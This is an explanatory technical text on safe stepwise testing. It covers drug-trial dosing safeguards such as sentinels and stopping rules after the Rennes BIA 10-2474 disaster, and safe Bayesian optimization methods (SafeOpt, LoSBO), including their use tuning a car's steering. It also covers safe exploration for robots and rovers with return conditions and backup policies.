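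One remaining possibility was that the drug had blocked FAAH so fully that it caused a harmful excess of anandamide. This fits the evidence poorly, because 20 mg a day also blocked FAAH almost fully, and the people who took that dose were unharmed. Other FAAH blockers have not caused similar injuries. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) lists a trial in which 112 people were assigned to one of them for eight weeks. Side effects were about as common as with placebo (77% and 81%).

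The committee's preferred explanation was that the drug had gradually built up in the brain and bound to something other than FAAH. In laboratory tests, BIA 10-2474 blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH. For a similar drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000. The committee could not decide whether the harm came from blocking related enzymes or from a fragment of the molecule binding to brain proteins. It thought a breakdown product of the drug was a less likely cause.

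Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, agree that the timing suggests accumulation but doubt that it was the cause. They argue that the body usually compensates when a drug blocks one enzyme, and that mice born without FAAH are healthy. These are good reasons to think blocking FAAH was not the problem, but much weaker reasons to doubt accumulation, since a drug that builds up can also act on other targets, as Mallet and colleagues suspect.

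Later reviews favour the committee's view. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that, after nearly 18 months of investigation, American and European regulators blamed off-target effects specific to this drug. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* gives the same explanation. Karakunnel and colleagues name several fat-processing enzymes in the brain as the likely targets but add that nobody has established the cause for certain.

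### Sentinels and staggered entry

One remedy is *sentinel dosing*, which Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues (2019) define in *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* as giving one person the drug before the rest of the first cohort. Another is *staggered entry*, which sets an observation period between each person, or small group, and the next. In the TGN1412 trial, participants received the drug ten minutes apart, which was too short a gap to be useful for either purpose.

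The DS-6016a trial in the first section used sentinels with a 24-hour gap. *First-in-human trial evaluating safety and pharmacokinetics of AT-752* describes the same arrangement for a dengue drug, but with a gap of at least 48 hours in every single-dose group.

The gap between dosing the sentinels and dosing the rest of the group has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. The Rennes trial used sentinels only for its very first single dose, with a gap of 24 hours. At 50 mg a day, even a 48-hour gap would have been too short, because the first symptoms came on day five. A week would probably have been long enough, since five of the six people on the drug fell ill. It would have lengthened that group's treatment period from 10 to 17 days.

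ANSM's committee recommended extending the practice to repeated doses, but not all European regulators insist on it. At a 2018 meeting that Breithaupt-Grögler and colleagues summarise, the British regulator said that a company could omit sentinels if it gave a good reason. The German regulator regularly objected when they were missing.

### Reviews and stopping rules

Waiting between groups helps only if the results arrive in time for the decision. The committee therefore recommended having drug levels from the dose immediately below before each increase. It also advised companies to plan for the volunteers with the highest levels, because an average over six people can hide someone who clears the drug slowly. Under the European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline, companies should similarly use results from the trial when deciding whether to continue dosing or begin the next part.

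A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will halt the trial. The Rennes protocol set its threshold at severe side effects in four of the eight volunteers in a group. Since two of the eight were on placebo, this would normally mean four of the six people on the drug. "Severe" meant that a person could not carry out everyday activities. The protocol had no threshold for life-threatening events or hospital admissions, and no rule for stopping treatment partway through a group, so one volunteer's coma did not automatically stop the others' next dose. A rule that paused dosing after any unexplained hospital admission would have spared five people their sixth dose, although nobody knows how much of their injury that dose caused.

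### Counting patients who are still under observation

Cancer drugs can cause harm after several courses of treatment, but waiting for every patient to finish can make a trial very slow. If each patient needs six three-week courses, the sixth cohort starts after 90 weeks when each cohort must finish treatment before the next begins, and after 15 weeks when each must finish only one course. With the shorter wait, results for most patients are still incomplete when the sixth cohort starts.

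Cheung and Chappell's *time-to-event continual reassessment method* (TITE-CRM) uses these incomplete results. It fits a curve of risk against dose, like the basic method, but gives each patient a weight. In the version that Barnett and colleagues use, the weight is:

weight = courses observed so far ÷ total courses

A patient who has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) immediately gets a weight of 1.

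Suppose a patient has completed two of six courses without a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). The patient's weight is 2 ÷ 6, or one third. To test a 30% risk over all six courses, the model multiplies it by this weight, which gives a 10% risk so far and a 90% chance of no DLT. For a patient who has completed all six courses, the chance of no DLT is 70%. The chance that three patients at the two-course stage all have no DLT is 0.9³, or 73%, so together they provide about as much evidence against a 30% risk as one patient who has finished without a DLT.

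These weights assume that harm is equally likely at any time during the observation period. If harm usually comes late, they count patients who have only just started too heavily. With a 24-week observation period, a fialuridine patient would have had a weight of one half after 12 weeks, just before the first liver failure. Barnett and colleagues note that the method can use other weights, but nobody knows which ones are right for a new drug.

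The start of such a trial needs particular care. In Barnett and colleagues' design, the dose goes up after every course until the first DLT. If DLTs appear only in the sixth course, cohorts may already be taking five higher doses.

### How long a controller should wait

A machine also needs time to respond to a new setting. Its *settling time* is how long it takes to get close to its final state. In a simple heating system, the gap between the current and final temperatures shrinks to e^(−t ÷ τ) of its original size, where t is the time since the change and τ is the system's time constant. After four time constants, less than 2% of the gap remains.

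Suppose a heater has a time constant of 10 minutes, each increase in power eventually adds 20 degrees, and the temperature must not rise by more than 30. Five minutes after the first increase, the temperature has risen by only 8 degrees. A program that treats this as the final result will predict that two increases add 16 degrees and will turn the power up again, so the temperature will eventually rise by 40 degrees. If the program waits 40 minutes, it will measure a rise of 19.6 degrees and can predict that a second increase would exceed the limit.

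A controller can avoid this mistake by staying at each setting for a minimum period before counting a good reading. It should count a bad reading at once, just as a trial immediately gives full weight to a dose-limiting toxicity.

Changing settings too often can do harm even if every setting is safe when left alone. Suppose each change can amplify a vibration up to fivefold, after which the vibration dies away at a rate of 0.5 per second. The vibration then takes up to ln 5 ÷ 0.5, or about 3.2 seconds, to return to its original size. If the controller keeps switching sooner than that, the vibration can grow with every change. Engineers call the minimum time between changes the *dwell time*. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of switched systems with average dwell-time*, prove for a broad class of systems that the wait only has to be long enough on average, so occasional quick changes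 are acceptable.

*Extremum seeking* controllers continually vary a setting slightly and move it in whichever direction improves the result. *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems* (Krstić and Wang, 2000) proves that this works near the best setting if, among other conditions, the variations are slow compared with the machine's response.

Wear and slow drift can take far longer to show than the settling time. A bearing may heat up over hours and a filter may clog over weeks, so a setting that passes a 40-minute test may still cause damage later. Engineers can look for early signs, such as rising vibration, and return regularly to a familiar setting to see whether the machine has changed.

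On the dial from the first section, setting 2 had a margin of 3 and setting 4.625 had a margin of 0.375. If a repeat test at 2 now gives a margin of 2.6, the margin there has dropped by 0.4. If it has dropped by the same amount across the dial, 4.625 has become harmful, although the program certified it from a correct measurement. The program should then discard the old readings, or at least subtract the drop from them, before it moves again.

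## Computing a safe step from a statistical model

The dial operator in the first section could measure each margin exactly. Real readings contain noise, so a program must calculate how low the true value could be before deciding how far to move. SafeOpt, the algorithm by Sui and colleagues, does both, and many later methods for tuning controllers are variations on it. These methods suit machines that an engineer can reset between tests, but a system whose state carries over from one action to the next needs further protection.

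### From a noisy reading to a lower bound

The user of SafeOpt supplies a starting set, a safety limit h, a Lipschitz constant L and a Gaussian process. In the original version, a single score f(x) measures how well a setting x performs, and the setting is safe if f(x) is at least h.

The Gaussian process needs a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the scores of two settings are related. A common choice is k = e^(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the *length scale*, which the user chooses. The value of k is 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as d increases. With a long length scale, one reading provides substantial information about distant settings.

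Before any test, a typical model gives every setting an estimated score of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Suppose the program then takes one reading y, with noise whose standard deviation is s. At distance d from the tested setting, the model gives:

estimate = k × y ÷ (1 + s²)

uncertainty = √(1 − k² ÷ (1 + s²))

With several readings, the program solves a matrix version of the same equations.

Take a new dial that starts at 0, a setting the operator knows to be safe. The first reading there is 0.81, s is 0.1 and ℓ is 0.5. If the program places its bounds two uncertainties either side of the estimate, it gets these figures (rounded):

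| Setting | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 1.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.99 | −1.87 | 2.09 |

At setting 1, the reading has told the model almost nothing.

### Two rounds with numbers

SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x in the certified set satisfies:

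l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is the dial's rule from the first section, with the lower bound l(x) in place of the exact margin. The largest step from x is therefore:

largest step = (l(x) − h) ÷ L

At setting 0, l is 0.6. If h is 0 and L is 2, the program can certify every setting up to 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 as safe.

SafeOpt next tests whichever *expander* or *maximizer* has the widest gap between its bounds. An expander is a certified setting that would enlarge the certified set if its score turned out to be as high as its upper bound. A maximizer is a certified setting that could still be the best, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.

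In the example, that is 0.3. Its upper bound of 1.78 is well above 0.60, so it could be the best setting, and a score of 1.78 there would certify another 0.89 of the dial. Suppose the reading at 0.3 is 0.59:

| Round | Setting tested | Reading | Lower bound there | Largest step | Certified set reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

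Unlike a ratio cap, this rule shortens the step as the margin shrinks.

The program can also lengthen a step by repeating a test. Four readings at setting 0 averaging 0.81 would halve the uncertainty, raise the lower bound to 0.71 and extend the first step to 0.35. More repeats could not extend it past about 0.4, which is the score itself divided by L.

SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has calculated for each setting, so a certified setting stays certified. This simplifies the mathematics but does not account for the wear and drift described in the previous section.

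Expanders are worth testing even when they score badly. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler program that always tested the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler program sometimes got stuck because it did not test low-scoring settings near the limit that led to better ones.

Some versions of SafeOpt drop the Lipschitz constant and certify any setting whose own lower bound is above the limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this with their drone. In the example, such a program could move only 0.19 after the first reading if the user chose a length scale of 0.5, but 0.37 if the user chose 1. These versions therefore still make an assumption about steepness, but it is now part of the kernel, where an engineer may find it harder to check.

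### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt keeps every test safe and, after enough tests, identifies a setting whose score is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best it could safely reach. The proof requires a safe starting set, a correct Lipschitz constant L, bounded noise and a limit on how complicated the function is.

The safety guarantee applies from the first test, but "enough tests" can be an impractically large number. With 100 reachable settings, a tolerance of 0.1, a δ of 1% and the noise in the example, the paper's formula requires more than 100 billion tests. Engineers who stop after 20 or 30 are relying on experience that the program usually finds a good setting much sooner.

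The theorem compares the result only with settings the program can reach. As on the first dial, those never include a safe stretch beyond a harmful gap. If the program could certify a setting on the far side of the gap from one on the near side, the same formula would also certify the harmful settings in between, because they are closer. That is impossible if the lower bound and L are correct. With two or more gains, the program may find a way around a harmful patch, but not if harmful settings completely surround the region it started in.

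Reaching a separate safe region requires information from another source. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) tests this approach in simulations of mobile phone antennas, where testing one new setting on a real network can take up to a day. Before adjusting a new antenna's tilt, the program finds another antenna that has responded similarly to changes in beam width and borrows ten data points on that antenna's tilt. In one example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions.

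This gets around the gap by assuming that two antennas that respond alike to beam width also respond alike to tilt, which was true in the simulations. If a hill blocks the signal of only one of them, the program may certify a harmful tilt as safe before it has run any tests there.

### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt switches between enlarging the certified set and looking for the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which tests only expanders until the set stops growing and then looks for the best setting inside it. In simulations of 100 tests each, StageOpt enlarged the set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best setting sooner.

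The separation helps when safety and benefit need different measurements. For example, a doctor can first ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable and measure how well it works later.

SafeOpt's own medical test used records of 351 electrical stimulations, with 126 electrode arrangements, in rats with spinal cord injuries. The program had to avoid arrangements that produced too weak a muscle response. It explored much of the reachable set safely, while a program with no safety rule soon broke the limit. The test favoured SafeOpt because the researchers had fitted its model to the same kind of data.

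Researchers used StageOpt to try to improve the grip of a patient who had lost the use of all four limbs. Over ten weeks, they ran 564 trials of stimulation patterns with a 32-electrode implant. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, based on preferences between patterns instead of numerical scores, while the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern.

StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns. The doctors were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the best one the doctors had chosen.

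With one patient and no comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the program. The model assumes that the patient's response to a pattern never changes, but ten weeks of practice alone might improve grip, which would make later patterns look better than earlier ones.

Stimulating the brain is riskier. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that safe limits vary between patients. In its simulations, standard Bayesian optimization performed poorly when treatments had small effects, as most do in neurology and psychiatry. The models were too uncertain at the edges of the range, so the algorithm tested there too often. SafeOpt might have a similar problem, since it also looks for the most uncertain settings, which often lie at the edge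 of the certified set.

### The constant that replaced the proof

The example above used bounds two uncertainties wide. SafeOpt's theorem requires a different multiple:

multiple = √(2B + 300 × γ × ln³(t ÷ δ))

B is a limit on the function's complexity, t is the round number, and γ measures how much t readings could reveal about the function. With the example's noise and a δ of 1%, the multiple is already about 260 in the first round. The lower bound at setting 0 would then be about −25 instead of 0.6, and the program could not move.

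Programmers therefore use the unproven constants mentioned in the first section. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found programs that used a multiple of 2, 3 or 4, and knew of none that used the proven multiple.

To see whether this mattered, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions and gave the model 10,000 sets of noisy readings from each. With a multiple of 2, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

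Leaving the bounds does harm only if the program then tests a harmful setting, so SafeOpt itself was also run. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit at least once.

They then replaced the constant with a newer proven multiple that a program can actually use. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give a closely related formula:

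multiple = B + (R ÷ s) × √(2 × ln(√D ÷ δ))

Here B limits the function's complexity directly, R limits the size of typical noise, and s is the noise level the model assumes. D is a determinant that the program calculates from the settings tested so far. After one reading in the example, D is 101. If R equals s and δ is 1%, the multiple is B + 3.7, so the first step depends heavily on B:

| Assumed B | Multiple | Lower bound at setting 0 | Largest step |
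|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 13.7 | −0.56 | None |
| 20 | 23.7 | −1.56 | None |

A program that assumes B = 10 could still start if it repeated the first test. After four readings with the same average, the lower bound would be 0.11 and the first step 0.06.

Fiedler and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations. They ran each program 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, all with a true complexity of 10, and each run had 20 tests. The last column shows how far the final setting's score had risen from the safety limit towards the best possible score.

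| Rule for the bounds | Runs that broke the limit, average | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

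In the second row, the program broke the limit in 0.86% of runs on average, which is below the 1% maximum the user had set. But the theorem's 1% guarantee covers every function that meets its assumptions, and on the worst one the program broke the limit in more than 13% of runs. An engineer has one machine and cannot know beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

These functions are artificial, and the researchers set the limit so that part of each range was harmful. The rates therefore don't predict how often real machines will break their limits. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their drone with a constant of 2 without trouble, but one successful session is little evidence of how often such sessions fail. The simulations do show that the guarantee quoted in papers on SafeOpt doesn't hold with this constant.

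### Why engineers cannot supply the complexity bound

The correct value of B removed the violations, so the obvious remedy is to work out B for each machine. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm* in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that a given kernel can describe. The norm is larger when a function is taller or wiggles more rapidly than expected under the kernel.

The norm bound B does not correspond to anything an engineer can measure or easily picture. A smooth bump of height 1, with the same shape and width as the kernel in the example, has a norm of 1. A bump of the same height but 75% as wide has a norm of 1.26. At 70% of the width, the norm is infinite and no value of B is large enough, although the last two curves look almost the same.

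Fiedler and colleagues reviewed known methods for calculating the norm and found none that derives an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Several methods approach the true value from below, so they can show that a guess is too low but not that it is high enough. These methods also need exact values of the function, but measurements from a real machine are noisy.

The engineer also cannot try several values of B and keep the one that works, because a trial with too low a value could break the machine, and SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even the first test must be safe. With a very high value, the program may never leave its starting point. Without a way to estimate the norm, nobody can tell whether 20 is very high or still too low.

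### LoSBO: using the reading directly

Fiedler and colleagues' solution is *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization* (LoSBO), which takes the statistical model out of the safety decision. It certifies a new setting x′ from a tested setting x if:

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here y is the reading at x and E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at x is therefore at least y − E. The true score at x′ can be lower than y − E by at most L times the distance between x and x′, so it is at least h.

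Suppose the readings in the example can be wrong by at most 0.2. The reading of 0.81 allows a step of (0.81 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.305, and the reading of 0.59 allows a step of 0.195. These steps are almost the same as SafeOpt's, but they don't depend on a length scale, a norm or a multiple. If L, E and the starting set are correct, every test is certain to be safe.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which certified setting to test next. A bad model can waste tests but cannot make the program choose a harmful setting, so engineers can adjust the kernel and the multiple during a run. Doing this with SafeOpt would endanger the machine.

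In the same simulations, LoSBO never broke the limit, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.9% of the best possible performance. It did better than SafeOpt did when given the correct B, because LoSBO could use a multiplier of 2 to guide its search without relying on that multiplier for safety.

Fiedler and colleagues set L to the steepest slope of the true function plus 10%. The proof guarantees safety for that L, so there could be no violations, and the experiment tested only how well LoSBO performs. An engineer with a real machine doesn't have the true function and has to find L some other way.

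Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L, the bound on steepness, from physics or a detailed simulation. Statisticians can also estimate it from data, but the tests that supply the data must themselves be safe. If L is too low, LoSBO can classify harmful settings as safe, as the operator of the first dial could have done.

A single L also has to be large enough for the steepest part of the range, so if the score falls sharply in one corner and changes gently elsewhere, the steps will be short everywhere. A function with a discontinuous drop has no finite L.

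Near the boundary, noise can push a safe setting's reading below h, and the machine may then make an unnecessary emergency stop. To prevent this, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the largest possible error. Every certified setting then has enough margin that even the worst error cannot push its reading below h, but the steps are shorter.

There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw none.

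Like SafeOpt, it needs a finite list of settings. With 101 values for each gain, as in the pendulum experiment, three gains give about a million combinations and six give about a trillion. The researchers therefore designed a variant that needs no list. It uses each reading to certify a ball of settings around the tested one as safe, and searches inside each ball for the most promising setting to test.

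### Tuning the steering of a car

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) moved LoSBO from simulation to a self-driving Opel Astra, where they used it to tune the controller that steers the car along a planned path. The car drove at about 55 km/h on the test track's two straights and more slowly in its two bends. They tested one controller setting per lap.

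In simulation, some settings followed the bends closely but made the car weave on the straight, so one score could not measure both performance and safety. The researchers scored how well the car kept to its path and added two separate safety limits. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) had developed this approach for SafeOpt in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*.

The first limit kept the car within 2 metres of its path. The second prevented it from turning faster than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second while it corrected its course. To check the second limit, the researchers added a false error of 1 metre to the controller's input on the long straight, as if a gust of wind had pushed the car sideways.

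Each limit has its own Lipschitz constant, and a setting must satisfy both. The researchers scaled every controller parameter to run from 0 to 1. For the first experiment, they assumed that the largest deviation from the path changes by at most 4 metres over that range, and the turning rate by at most 1.5 radians per second. The table works out one step with invented readings and errors:

| | Distance from path | Turning rate |
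|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2 m | 0.2 rad/s |
| Largest value in the lap | 1 m | 0.1 rad/s |
| Possible error | 0.1 m | 0.02 rad/s |
| Margin left | 0.9 m | 0.08 rad/s |
| Lipschitz constant | 4 | 1.5 |
| Largest step | 0.225 | 0.053 |

The next setting could differ by at most 0.053, or about 5% of the range, even though the car had stayed well inside its lane.

The car didn't stop between laps, so the program had to choose the next setting while the car was still driving with the current one. It therefore certified settings using only completed laps. A copilot could watch the results as they came in.

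The researchers first tuned one parameter, starting from a cautious value. In 15 laps the program explored nearly all of the safe range and improved the score by 70%. They then started from a safe setting found in that experiment and tuned three parameters together, raising the constant for distance from 4 to 10. The score improved by about another 28% in 13 laps. The car stayed within both limits in both experiments.

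This is good evidence that the method can work on a real car in a few laps, but weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the Lipschitz constants came from expert judgement and simulation. For the turning rate, the researchers used a constant of 3 in the simulations and half that on the car, which allowed steps twice as long. They may have had good reasons for the change, but if the new value was too low, the proof would not have applied.

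A communication fault also sent some false readings to the program during the laps. Menn and colleagues later recovered the correct values from the car's logs, and they describe the method as robust to such errors. The car stayed safe, but the proof does not guarantee safety when a reading is too high by more than E. Such a reading can lead LoSBO to certify a harmful setting, and LoSBO never withdraws a certificate.

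Menn and colleagues simulated LoSBO and SafeOpt, running each program 100 times with one, two and three parameters. Neither ever broke a limit, so the simulations don't clearly favour LoSBO on safety. LoSBO scored about as well as SafeOpt when both waited for each result before choosing the next setting, and better with two or three parameters when it chose the next setting during the current lap.

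The best setting in the one-parameter experiment lay close to the edge of the safe range. Performance is often best there, but such a setting leaves little room for a wet road or worn tyres. An engineer who wants the car to stay safe in daily use may prefer a slightly worse setting with a larger margin.

### Newer ways to bound the uncertainty

Some recent work keeps the complexity bound and addresses other weaknesses. An ordinary Gaussian process is slow on large datasets because doubling the number of readings multiplies the computation by about eight. Jagdt and colleagues replace the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, which makes the model much faster. Their bound adds an allowance for whatever the waves cannot represent, and it holds for all settings at once with a stated probability. The user still needs to know B, which is the problem that led to LoSBO.

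The method Tokmak and colleagues used to tune their pendulum requires neither B nor L. The user describes what kind of function to expect, the program draws random functions of that kind, and their highest and lowest values become the bounds.

In one of the paper's examples, with 1,000 settings, the program drew 674 functions, and 28 of them touched the edge of the band at some point. If the true function is one more draw of the same kind, the chance that it would stick out of the band is roughly 28 in 675, or 4%. The program allows for random variation in the draws and guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that this chance is at most 10%. An older version of the theory would have required 21,338 functions for the same guarantee.

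This method can handle sudden drops, which LoSBO cannot, as long as the user includes them in the description. But if the real machine has a drop and the random functions are all smooth, the bounds can miss it completely. The user no longer has to find a number that is hard to determine, but verifying the description is also hard.

The guarantee covers only one round at a time. It also applies to a function drawn at random from the user's description, so it can hold on average and still fail badly for one particular machine, as it did in the simulations with a constant of 2. For the pendulum, Tokmak and colleagues chose the kernel, a length scale of 0.01 and the spread of the random functions before the first round, and the guarantee depends on those choices being right.

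## Making sure the controller can get back

The researchers tuning the pendulum could stop it after each run and start the next with the rod upright. A rover exploring Mars can't be reset this way, so each move begins where the last one ended. A new position can therefore meet the safety limit and still trap the rover, if every way out is harmful or untested.

### A safe dead end

Suppose a robot explores a building with weak floors, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. The building plans show that five squares can bear the robot's weight, and nobody has checked the other four.

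| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound (start) | Sound | Unchecked |
| 2 | Sound | Unchecked | Sound |
| 3 | Sound, but one step lower | Unchecked | Unchecked |

The robot can drop from A2 to A3 but cannot climb back. The floor at A3 will hold, but the only other exit is B3, which might collapse. A program that checks only whether the next square will hold will drive the robot into A3, where it must either stay for good or risk entering B3.

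In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety to include the ability to return. They compared this to skiers avoiding a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. Most earlier learning algorithms assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that the system can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

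In Moldovan and Abbeel's version, someone may recall the robot at any time, and its chance of getting home must be no lower than a threshold the user sets. When moves have random results, a list of safe squares cannot ensure this, because safety depends on the whole policy, including how often the robot crosses each square. If each crossing of a certain square carries a 1% risk of a breakdown, a robot that crosses it 100 times has only a 37% chance of surviving.

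The robot also needs a single plan for getting home that works despite its uncertainty about the map. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way back is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A way back exists on both maps, but if a wrong turn is fatal, the robot has only a 50% chance of getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This condition rules out some safe policies, but every policy that meets it is safe if the robot's beliefs about its surroundings are right.

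### SafeMDP's three conditions

SafeOpt, the algorithm from the previous section, assumes that the program can test any certified setting next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts it to systems that have to travel from one state to another. The adapted algorithm, SafeMDP, needs a finite list of states and an exact model of where each action leads, but it has to learn which states are safe.

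A new state must meet three conditions before SafeMDP may visit it:

1. The evidence certifies the state as safe, using the same Lipschitz formula as SafeOpt.
2. The system can reach it in one move from the states already approved.
3. From there, some path leads back to the approved states through certified states only.

In the building, B2 fails the first condition because nobody has checked it. C2 is sound but fails the second because every route to it crosses an unchecked square. A3 fails the third. The robot can therefore visit only B1 and A2 from its start. The path back can take several moves and include certified states that the robot has never visited, so a one-way drop is acceptable if a certified path leads back to the top.

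SafeMDP picks the state with the most uncertain safety from the approved states where a good reading could certify others. The system travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement, which SafeMDP uses to update its Gaussian process. The starting set must let the system travel between any two of its states. A single state is enough if the system can stay there.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeMDP never visits a harmful state and eventually classifies as safe every state it could safely reach and certify, up to a chosen measurement tolerance. Like SafeOpt's proof, theirs needs a correct Lipschitz constant and a bound on the safety function's complexity, which is a weakness in practice.

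### The simulated Mars rover

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars Science Laboratory rover, using heights measured from orbit for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. It can travel only 20 metres before it has to wait for new instructions from Earth, so a program that explores safely by itself would save a lot of time.

The simulated rover moved between squares one metre wide. The program limited slopes to 25 degrees to leave a safety margin, so the rover could climb at most 0.47 metres per move instead of 0.58. Because the limit applied to climbing, the program could let the rover go down a slope that it would not let it climb. One corner of the patch had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

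The researchers compared five strategies, each for 525 rounds or until the rover attempted an unsafe move:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater |
| Same safety and return checks, but always measuring the most uncertain safe move | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Safety check without a return check | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
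| No safety check | Crossed the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after exploring for a while |

The third strategy never tried to climb a slope steeper than the limit, but on Mars it would still have ended the mission.

This was one simulation on one patch of ground, and the rover always arrived exactly where the program sent it, whereas a real rover can slip on sand. The researchers also tuned the model to the terrain and, like many users of SafeOpt, replaced the proven width of the confidence bounds with a constant meant to provide safety in each round, not over the whole journey.

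### Exploring only what the task needs

SafeMDP tries to map everything the rover can safely reach, even if the rover only needs to get to one rock. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this inefficiency with GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). A separate program, which may not account for safety, proposes where to go, and GoOSE determines whether the system may go there.

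GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The cautious set contains those that meet all three of SafeMDP's conditions on the evidence so far. The hopeful set contains those that could still meet them if future measurements turn out as well as possible. GoOSE accepts a proposed state if it is in the cautious set and rejects it if it is outside the hopeful set. If the state is in the hopeful set but not the cautious set, GoOSE takes measurements at safe states that could help open a route to it, until it can accept or reject the proposal.

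The researchers compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 64 journeys at 16 sites on Mars, again in simulation. To find a first safe path, GoOSE needed on average 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP. Its path cost while exploring was 12.7% of SafeMDP's, and each round took 38% of the computing time. A large saving is unsurprising because SafeMDP cannot aim at a destination.

A third program, SEO, did aim at the destination. It needed 38% as many measurements as SafeMDP and 0.7% as much travel, far less travel than GoOSE needed. But each round took five times as long to compute as SafeMDP's, and SEO, unlike GoOSE, is not guaranteed to find a safe path whenever one exists. In the worst case, though, GoOSE may have to explore as much as SafeMDP.

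### Planning every move with a backup

A car at speed can't stop and wait while its program computes the next action, as a rover can. The program therefore needs a *backup policy*, a trusted policy that can take over and keep the system safe. Before each exploratory action, the program checks that the backup policy could still keep the system safe afterwards.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The program wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one second. During that second the car covers 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second. The backup policy, full braking, then needs:

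stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 144 ÷ 10 = 14.4 metres

The whole plan takes 25.4 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the program can go ahead. If it is 25 metres away, the car will still be 14 metres from the wall after one second, but it will no longer be able to stop in time.

The program repeats the check before every action. In the first case, the wall is 19 metres away after the first second. Accelerating again would use 13 metres, and stopping would then take another 19.6, so the program brakes instead. The car stops 4.6 metres short of the wall. Even if the program had failed to find a new plan at that point, it could still have used the braking plan it had already checked.

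When the program cannot predict exactly how the car will respond, it has to check the worst case that its data allow. If a wet road could reduce the braking rate to 4 m/s², the plan takes 29 metres and is still acceptable. If the rate could be as low as 3.5 m/s², the plan takes 31.6 metres and the program must refuse it. Data from gentler braking can narrow the range of possible rates, so the program can later approve actions it had to refuse before.

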